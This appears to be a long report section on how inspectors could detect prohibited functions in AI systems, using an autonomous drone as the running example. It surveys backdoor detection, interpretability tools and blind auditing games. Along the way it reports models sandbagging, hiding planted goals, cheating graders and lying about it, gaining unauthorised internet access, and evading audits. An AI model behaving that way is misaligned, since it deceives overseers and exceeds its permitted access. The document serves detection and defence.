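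Testing a system in ordinary use works best for functions that it performs all the time. Volkswagen's cars polluted on everyday journeys, and a call centre that scores its employees' anger presumably does so every working day, so an unannounced visit has a fair chance of detecting the scoring. But an army may want its drones to choose targets only in a war. It could install the prohibited software when the war starts, or enable the function with a secret code. A peacetime test would then miss the function, however realistic the test was.

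Language models also make realism difficult because they can be wrong about what is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. An auditor therefore shouldn't dismiss a violation because the model called its surroundings fake, since it may do the same in real use.

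The most realistic test can also be the most dangerous. The July exercise showed how Mythos 5 treats strangers on the internet because it used a live connection, but a stranger was attacked as a result. The institute no longer connects its cyber tests to the internet by default. Its simulated exercises put nobody at risk, but GPT-6 Astra usually recognised them as simulations. The drone's auditor faces the same trade-off between realism and safety, since a good recogniser may be able to tell a warm dummy from a soldier, but the auditor cannot put real soldiers in the trench.

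## Evidence from weights and activations

An auditor with white-box access can test the drone's recogniser on photographs of real soldiers without endangering them, because the network runs just as well on an ordinary computer. For each photograph, the auditor can also record the activations, which are the values the network computes between the picture and the score. Nobody can identify a prohibited function just by reading these activations and the network's millions of weights, so researchers have built several kinds of tool to help.

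### Searching for planted triggers

IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop detectors for backdoors, which it calls Trojans. The programme focused on finished models because organisations often get models from outside suppliers and never see the training data. An arms inspector may well be in the same position. Teams from universities and companies built the detectors, and separate teams tested them on models the detectors' developers had not seen, from image classifiers to large language models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main kinds of detector.

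Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. A typical detector calculates a few statistics for each layer, such as the size of its largest weights, and passes them to a classifier trained on a reference set of clean and backdoored networks. The classifier outputs a probability that the new network contains a backdoor. This method is fast, but Reese and colleagues report that it works best on small models for which a reference set exists. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to detect statistically.

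A recogniser small enough for a drone is therefore a fairly good case for weight analysis. But the auditor would have to train the reference networks, and could plant in them only the kinds of backdoor he or she had thought of. A high probability of a backdoor would mean that the recogniser's weights resemble those of a network with one of these backdoors. It wouldn't reveal the trigger or its effect, so the owner could plausibly call the resemblance a coincidence. A low probability wouldn't rule out a backdoor that the owner had planted in some other way.

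Trigger inversion works backwards from the effect. Suppose the drone may attack lorries without an operator, and the auditor suspects that some printed pattern makes the recogniser classify a person as a lorry. The auditor pastes a random patch into a few hundred photographs of people and uses gradients to adjust the patch, a little at a time, until the network's answer is "lorry" for nearly all of them. To favour small patches, the search minimises

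(average error, counting "lorry" as the right answer) + λ × (size of the patch)

where λ sets the price of each extra pixel. A patch that covers the whole person can fool almost any network, so the auditor looks at how small it can get. If 30 pixels are enough for "lorry" but every other wrong answer takes 1,000, someone may have trained the network to respond to those 30.

This was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially once the models grew larger, though it takes much more computing power than weight analysis. The auditor can also check the result by printing the patch, sticking it on a dummy and flying the drone past.

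A patch that works may exploit a weakness that nobody planted. TrojAI's researchers found that networks often develop weaknesses similar to planted backdoors because they learn shortcuts from their training data. A network that has seen cows mainly on grass, for example, may rely on the grass to recognize them. An attacker can exploit some of these "natural" Trojans just like planted ones. A rule on capability is concerned with whether the drone would attack people wearing the pattern, and it would in either case. Under a rule on design purpose, the auditor would also have to show that somebody put the weakness there, and the patch is little evidence of that.

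An unsuccessful search rules out only the kind of trigger it was designed to find. A search for small patches won't find a trigger that consists of a certain bridge in the background. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some simple models no efficient search can succeed. Gradients help only if the system responds gradually, so that a half-right patch slightly raises the score for "lorry". They don't help with ordinary code that compares a radio message with a secret 64-bit number, because a message with one wrong bit has the same effect as a random one.

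Detectors that worked on images often needed a lot of extra work before they worked on text. Reese and colleagues consider the older methods obsolete for large language models, where a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation and there are far too many possible inputs to search. A newer method avoids the search by comparing two versions of a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) took language models that had acquired backdoors or other unwanted behaviour through fine-tuning, and compared each neuron (a unit in the network) with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They used the differences to find the neurons behind the behaviour and to build auditing methods that detect it from the weights. The comparison requires a copy of the earlier version, so it might suit a treaty under which inspectors approve one version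 of the drone's network, keep it under seal and compare every update with it.

If the auditor finds a backdoor, the owner may offer to remove it. TrojAI's teams could weaken backdoors but could not be certain that a repaired model was clean, and the report describes complete removal as an unsolved problem. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem with "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than delete it. An auditor would do better to insist on a new network, trained on data the auditor has checked, than to accept a repaired one.

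### What a probe can find

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. To find out whether the drone's recogniser represents people, the auditor runs it on a few thousand photographs, half of them with a person in view, and records the activations a₁ to aₙ of one layer. The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ + c))

and training adjusts the v's and c until p is close to 1 for photographs with a person and close to 0 for the others. The auditor then tries the probe on new photographs. If it gets 98% of them right, the layer contains information about whether a person is in the picture.

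Finding a concept in a network's activations shows that the network represents it, but not what the system uses it for. A rescue drone that looks for survivors has to represent people, and so does a delivery drone that must not land on them. A probe will find "person" in both of these, and in permitted and prohibited armed drones alike. Similarly, speech software may represent anger without breaking the ban on inferring emotions at work.

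A negative result can be more useful than a positive one. If no probe can detect a representation of people in the network of a drone built to target lorries, the drone probably isn't aiming at people. But a simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and a network trained on street scenes is likely to learn to represent people even if its makers didn't intend it to.

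Probes can also succeed for bad reasons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by luck. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes and several other tools likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One reason is that a random network scrambles a picture without destroying the information in it, so the probe itself can learn to find people in the scrambled version.

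An auditor of the drone could make the salmon mistake. Suppose the auditor checks 10,000 units for a correlation with some suspicious condition, such as the scenery of the test range, and accepts any correlation that would arise by chance only once in 1,000 cases. About ten units will pass even if none of them has anything to do with the condition. The auditor can guard against this by repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights and on one from a drone known to comply. A finding that also appears in those networks is not evidence of a prohibited function.

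### Dictionaries of features

Probes find only what the auditor thinks of looking for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that rewrites the activations a as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current input. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activations closely and penalises it for using many features at once. The features come without names, so a person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common.

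For the drone, the dictionary might contain unsurprising features, such as those for helmets, people lying down and lorries seen from above. A feature that responds to the wooden targets on the army's test range would be a good reason to ask why the model has it, and the auditor might never have thought to train a probe for those targets.

If no suspicious feature turns up, the dictionary may only have gaps, since its contents depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. In earlier research on a language model with a secret objective, AI auditing agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents behind the objective. An outside auditor will rarely have the right training data.

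Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and were disappointed with the results. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), they had expected probes built on a few clear features to work better on unfamiliar inputs than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. They had measured progress by how closely an autoencoder reproduced the activations, and found it hard to say how much it helped to reduce an error that was still substantial. They still think sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering things nobody expected.

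### Activations turned into text

It takes an expert to read the output of such tools (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers have developed a tool that produces sentences instead (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations.

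Training has two stages. The verbaliser has never received activations as input and would write nonsense at first, so the researchers begin by fine-tuning both models on activations paired with summaries of the text they came from, written by another language model. In the second stage there are no model answers. The verbaliser tries several descriptions and learns to favour those that help the reconstructor, which improves at the same time. Together they reduce the average of

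‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the list of activations, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers convert this error into a score that is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activations, and 1 if it is perfect. The score reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. The researchers checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

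The tool has helped explain some strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a small automated script) in a task after being told not to, and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't used one. The descriptions contained reasoning about how to mislead the grader, none of which appeared in the model's written notes.

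Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness that a model never puts into words. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any mentioned a test. In Anthropic's everyday coding sessions, this flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test in writing. According to the technology site Noqta, the rate was about 16% for one set of destructive coding tasks, 26% for a coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

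These percentages are useful mainly for comparisons. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because the 50 points missed the few relevant sentences.

The most direct evidence for auditors comes from a test in which AI agents had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model had been trained on texts that included documents about an invented research paper on the errors of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to this paper, for example, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 such errors and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without seeing any of the model's training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this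 possible, and a sparse autoencoder trained on general data didn't reliably help. Noqta reports success rates of 12% to 15% with the new tool and under 3% without it.

A tool that succeeds 15% of the time is still useful if the auditor can try again. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have a 96% chance of finding the secret at least once, compared with at most 46% at the lower rate. But repeated attempts on one model may fail for the same reason. Autoencoders that read a later layer of this model never mentioned reward models, though they mentioned some of the individual quirks. An auditor who had picked that layer could have repeated the analysis many times and still missed the quirks' common cause.

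False statements are the more serious weakness. Given a text on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions are more reliable about general themes than about details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring points. They could check claims about the text against the text itself, but there is no such check for claims about what the model intends, which an auditor would most like to use. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that one can't trace which part of the activations led to a description, and that the verbaliser may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge both problems, and suspect that some information, such as the trigger of a backdoor, may be impossible for a model to put into words.

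The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every point it describes, so covering every point in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The method can't be used on the drone's recogniser, because a copy of an image classifier can't produce text. It would become relevant if the owner used a language model to propose targets or plan attacks.

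### From recognising to firing

The tools described so far show what a network contains. To find out whether the network's behaviour depends on those contents, the auditor has to change something inside the network and observe the result. In ablation, the auditor removes a component, for instance by setting a unit's activation to zero, and runs the same inputs again. The component can also be a pattern spread over many units. If a probe has identified a pattern v that represents "person", the auditor can subtract whatever amount of v is present in the activations and leave the rest unchanged.

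Suppose the drone fires at dummies, but holds fire after the auditor removes the pattern that represents people in its network. The removal may simply have broken the network, so the auditor should check that the drone still recognises lorries, and that it still fires at dummies after a random pattern of the same size is removed instead. If both checks succeed, firing depends on the network's representation of people.

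If an auditor switches off one "person" unit and the drone goes on firing, the auditor has learned very little, because other parts of the network may hold the same information. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it usually takes changes to many neurons before a language model gets a fact wrong.

Even a successful ablation doesn't distinguish the permitted drone from the forbidden one, because both depend on recognising people. Without a representation of people, the permitted drone draws no boxes on the operator's screen, so the operator selects nobody and the drone doesn't fire. The forbidden drone doesn't fire either. If the two drones have the same weights, no tool that examines only the network can tell them apart.

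The auditor therefore has to follow the score after it leaves the network, where ordinary code handles it and testing is much simpler. The auditor feeds the surrounding program a made-up score of 0.93, sends no message from the operator and watches the firing circuit, first with the radio link working and then with it dead. This test requires neither a photograph nor the network. The code may still contain a hidden condition, but programmers can look for one by reading the code.

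Some designs have no such boundary. One large network could take in both the camera picture and the radio signal and output a command to fire. The auditor would then have to find the activations that represent the operator's choice, and could copy them from a run in which the operator selected a dummy into a run in which nobody did. If the drone fires only with the copied activations, its firing depends on the operator's choice, at least in the scenes tested. This would be much weaker evidence than a few readable lines of code, so a treaty might reasonably require the operator's command to pass through ordinary code that an inspector can check.

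Auditors can also use such changes to improve behavioural tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misconduct, the rate had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. The company's researchers then used a technique called steering to subtract the pattern of activations that represented being tested. According to Nanda and colleagues, the rate rose to about 8%. An owner could object that the altered model isn't the one in use, and the alteration might have caused some of the bad behaviour. Still, the 0% had clearly been too reassuring. If the drone's network represented the test range, the auditor could subtract that representation and fly the tests again, but this wouldn't help if the drone used ordinary code to recognise the range by satellite position.

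### How far these tools can go

Reverse-engineering a whole network would come close to what an auditor needs to show that a function is absent. Researchers once hoped to do this, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote at the time that recent breakthroughs had convinced him interpretability was on the right track and had a real chance of success. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up that goal in favour of problems on which it could measure its progress, such as suppressing evaluation awareness. A near-complete account of a network still seemed far out of reach, though they didn't rule out that the more ambitious work would eventually pay off. In an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he saw no realistic way to "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

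An auditor who has to judge a drone this year can use only existing methods, which are partial and poor at showing that a function is absent. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* raises this problem by asking how you know that you didn't just miss it. One reader responded to the announcement by arguing that researchers who choose their work by its expected usefulness will miss important discoveries, because nobody can say in advance what a major discovery will be good for. That may be right about science in the long run, but the auditor can't wait for those discoveries.

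Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the company's interpretability team now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring their written reasoning may catch less. Anthropic already bases some monitors of its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caution is more convincing because Anthropic has an incentive to present its own tools favourably.

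The strongest case for optimism comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 paper by Cammarata at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. It argues that researchers were wrong to give up on reading networks unit by unit, which they did because single units seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata and his colleagues had once found almost no units they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he could interpret 99% to 100% of them. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls all this a working hypothesis.

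He attributes much of the apparent muddle to neurons that branch out during training. One started by detecting the letters "iy", then went on to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The things such a neuron detects are related, but they look incoherent to someone who sees only the final network.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), supports the claim with measurements. In one language model, switching off about 92% of the neurons in the parts tested, and keeping only those most active on each token, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token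 as the smallest, so there are more neurons to interpret even if each one is clear.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and some of them have independent support. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

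For the drone, the result on image classifiers is the promising one. If it holds up, a treaty could require recognisers to use a legible design, and an inspector could go through the units one by one. But researchers infer what a unit does from the inputs they show it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and whether its explanations would survive gibberish or malicious prompts. An inspector would label a unit "lorry" if it responded to lorries in every photograph they tried, even though it could also respond to a pattern on a soldier's jacket that only the drone's owner knows about.

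## Blind trials with planted behaviours

An inspector who searches the drone's network and finds nothing needs to know how often the same search would have found a prohibited function that was there. Researchers measure this with auditing games, in which a red team trains an unwanted behaviour into a model and a blue team examines the model without knowing what the red team did. The red team then reveals what it did, and the researchers count what the blue team missed. The TrojAI programme tested its backdoor detectors in a similar way, but the newer games mostly use language models and let the blue team choose its methods.

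Auditors learn more from failing a blind trial than from passing it. If competent auditors miss a planted behaviour, an owner could probably hide a similar one, whereas auditors who find it might still have been beaten by a better red team. A trial also needs some models with no planted behaviour, because otherwise auditors who accuse every model would get a perfect score.

### A language model with a secret goal

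Most later work builds on the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models, much like the chocolate-recommending model described earlier, and to conceal this. Four human teams then investigated the model. Three uncovered its goal, according to *AuditBench* by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). This result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and the game did not measure how often the teams would have accused an honest model.

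People who know the answer can't play the game again, so researchers built AI agents that can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools uncovered the goal in 13% of attempts, and it tended to fix on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Only four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the agents probably repeated one another's mistakes, or some found the answer and it got lost in the combined report. Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to finding the goal. Anthropic used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on a model that is new to their developers.

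A method that works on one model can fail on another with the same goal. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. The original model sometimes revealed its goal when it had to write the user's side of a conversation (1.2% of samples) or continue a text about "the assistant" (11.4%). At 11.4%, an auditor who takes 20 samples has a 91% chance of getting at least one that reveals the goal. On the rebuilt model, both rates were close to zero.

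### Five models, two of them sandbagging

In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, the blue team accused all three honest models of sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five language models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse on certain tests than they could have unless the input contained a secret trigger. The red team could use the trigger to prove that these models still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the red team was allowed to give them odd habits.

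The blue team had three or four members and one small, honest model for comparison. In the first phase, they spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. In the second, before being told their score from the first, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate that it sandbags, first phase | Second phase |
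|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

If an estimate above 50% counts as an accusation, the team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time, so these results don't prove that the methods are worse than guessing. The team's estimates are probably exaggerated, because it could win only by giving every sandbagger at least 90% and every honest model at most 50%. Still, after the first phase the team said it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

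Odd habits made some honest models look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, which triggered the deception probes, and Maple sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic in the middle of its reasoning. An AI tool that read Baobab's answers to a set of science questions also flagged its accuracy of 49.9% because it was so close to 50%.

Yew had no planted behaviours. It was a copy of the small honest model the team used for comparison, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better than the small one, and when it didn't, they concluded that it was deliberately underperforming. An arms inspector could make the same mistake with a drone that carries a more powerful chip than its declared software needs.

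Prompting also misled the team. They tried many prompts and looked for surprising improvements, but honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, sometimes after a prompt unrelated to the task. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the team couldn't use the comparison model to judge how much improvement was normal.

The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, and using them would have somewhat improved the team's predictions. But the team could not establish what the probes were measuring and largely ignored them, which seems reasonable given how the probes had responded to Baobab's grammar.

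### Training on a single example

In the second phase, the blue team took one correct solution to a test question and fine-tuned a model on it repeatedly. This restored Cedar's full performance, which showed the team that Cedar was sandbagging. They ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, so the method worked on both sandbaggers.

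Score gains were a poor detector because honest models can improve too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the team continued to suspect it. The small comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. Oak's 35-point gain probably included some new skill, since the secret trigger had raised its score by only 13 points.

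An auditor enforcing a rule on capability may not mind if the audit taught the system the behaviour, because such a rule applies whether or not the system was holding back before. Under a rule on function, the result would prove very little, since the owner could reply that the behaviour came from the audit. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model with a planted trigger may be easier to unlock than one whose underperformance was not planted.

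### Fifty-six models and one investigator

With only two sandbaggers in a game, luck has a large effect on the result. *AuditBench* has 56 models, with 14 behaviours planted in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear constantly, while others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only on one subject. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

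The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt it submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. This test is lenient compared with a treaty inspection, where one correct accusation out of ten would hardly count as a success.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with plain chat and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool uses a second AI model to write the openings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continues outside the usual chat format. In two thirds of the attempts where the agent could have written such openings itself, it never did.

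White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. The average success rate rose from 40.2% with plain chat to 46.9% with white-box tools among models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. Among models with the stronger kind, it fell by three to four points. One tool, which alters activations to make a model more honest, brought the overall rate down to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those.

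A tool can also produce good evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent made better use of the autoencoder with another model, which secretly opposed AI regulation. The autoencoder brought up features about regulation and criticism of governments, and the agent found the opposition in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 with plain chat.

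The agent's average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. An inspector cannot know which group a real system would resemble. Because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, these rates also do not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

### Better tools and stronger auditors

Newer tools have improved on this, though not by much when an investigator has to search blindly. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one language model and trained an add-on that makes each copy describe what was planted in it. With the add-on, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, hardly more than the 58.0% that AuditBench reports for its best tool, though in the new paper's own comparison the next-best method reached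 only 53%.

With the add-on, the institute's two sandbaggers also described themselves as sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The method therefore gives a signal, but an auditor who treated one such statement as proof would wrongly flag many models that don't sandbag.

*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) planted a liking for owls or for the soft drink Fanta in small language models. An auditor who never raises the subject of animals or drinks would see nothing unusual. The paper's detection method trains an add-on to reproduce the differences between the suspect model and its original version. The add-on is too small to hold all of them, so a consistent bias tends to survive and become stronger, while more scattered differences disappear. This raised the AuditBench agent's success rate from 13% to 30%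 for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. The method requires a copy of the original model, which an inspector might get from a commercial supplier but probably not from an army.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., November 2026) compared how well human and AI auditors detected sabotage in records of research, rather than in models. A researcher carried out ten experiments honestly, then repeated them in a way that led to a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five human auditors with AI assistance spent up to 90 minutes on each record and estimated the probability of sabotage. Given one sabotaged and one honest record, they rated the sabotaged one as more suspicious 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 73% and GPT-6 Astra 74%, even though the humans could rerun experiments and the models could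 not. With only 22 records, the models' lead could be due to chance.

The human auditors fully explained only 17% of the tricks they encountered, compared with 32% for Fable 5.1. Of the 33 tricks in the records, 16 were missed by every human who encountered them. About half the records were sabotaged, far more than an inspectorate would expect. If only 1% were sabotaged and the humans' error rates stayed the same, only about 1.6% of the records they flagged would actually be sabotaged.

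### Knowing what to look for

A treaty inspector should have a much easier task than an AuditBench investigator, who has to work out what is wrong with a model. The treaty names the prohibited function, so the inspector only has to find out whether the system performs it. When Anthropic gave an AI agent the description of a behaviour and asked it to write a test, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

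*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that most resembles a treaty inspection, which took place at Anthropic in January 2026. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results. He judged all five models correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by random guessing. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

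The agent's own report identified only the most blatant saboteur. The agent had caught the other two in individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid this evidence, partly because the harmless models also misbehaved occasionally. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treaty inspectors allowed to see only a summary score would have missed two of the three saboteurs.

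The auditor had two advantages that an inspector might lack. He normally does this job in the company's real audits, so he knew the models well. More importantly, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The institute's blue team also knew exactly what it was looking for, but did badly against models built to deceive it.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) varied what auditors knew while keeping the models the same. They trained language models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only in conversations with certain users. Five methods with fixed prompts found nothing when the auditor knew only that there might be a secret loyalty, and still found nothing when the auditor knew which situations triggered it. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17% of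 attempts on one model, and many attempts with the other methods found nothing. Telling the auditor what to look for helped, but the methods were still too unreliable for an inspector to depend on.

Even an auditor who knew both the name and the trigger could have reached the wrong conclusion without a control. An automated auditor given both drew loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of conversations, and similar behaviour from the untrained version of the same model in 70%.

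*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising method for an auditor who knows the function but not the trigger, which is roughly the inspector's position. The auditor fine-tunes the model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour, but allows only a small share of the adjustable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour under some hidden condition learns it more readily than one that doesn't. In the paper's first experiments, this method distinguished five models with a hidden behaviour from five without one, which ten ordinary ways of drawing out a behaviour could not do.

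The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. After training with 5% of the adjustable weights, its score for this behaviour was 64% of its score after training with all of them. It scored zero on two bad behaviours that it isn't known to have. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method depends on choosing a suitable share of weights and on having something to compare the result with. It could work for the drone only if the function is in the network.

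### Looking for something that someone is hiding

The institute's researchers also ran a practice round in which the red team made only a token effort at concealment. With 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three honest models. In the real game, the blue team did much worse despite having four times as long in the first phase alone. The models differed between the rounds, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that concealment makes detection harder. It also fits the drop in AuditBench's success rates when the models had stronger training against confessing.

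A cheating state would have further advantages over these red teams. It could study the inspectors' methods for years and rehearse against them. It could put the function in the code, the settings or a later update, whereas the red teams in these games had to put it in the model's weights. The institute's red team also wasn't allowed to train its models to defeat probes and other white-box detectors, a restriction that no treaty could enforce on an army.

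Hiding a function would be harder for a state than for a red team in one respect, because an army has to rely on its drones in a war and not just in a test. Somebody has to know how to switch the function on, commanders have to trust it, and engineers have to repair it when it fails. Any of these people might talk or leave a document behind. Auditing games that give the blue team only a model leave out this kind of evidence, so they may make an inspector's task look harder than it would be.

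### A trial on target selection

A trial for the drone would need whole drones, or at least complete copies of their software running in a simulator. The red team should be free to put the prohibited function anywhere, including the recogniser, the program around it, the settings file and the response to a radio signal. The team would have to prove afterwards that the function works, as the institute's red team did with its secret triggers. Otherwise the blue team might be blamed for missing a function that didn't work.

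Both teams would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as target selection, or the blue team's score would depend on who was judging. The simplest solution is to use only clear cases in the first round, such as a drone that fires at a dummy when no operator has selected anything. A second round should include unclear cases, such as an operator who marks only a trench, because inspectors would meet them in practice.

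The permitted drones need to be designed as carefully as the forbidden ones. Some should have lawful features that look suspicious, like Baobab's double negatives. One might destroy itself when it loses its radio link, and another might have a tracking error that occasionally sends it to the wrong dummy. A third could contain unused code from a rescue drone that searches for people on its own. If only the forbidden drones had oddities like these, the inspectors could identify them without checking for the prohibited function.

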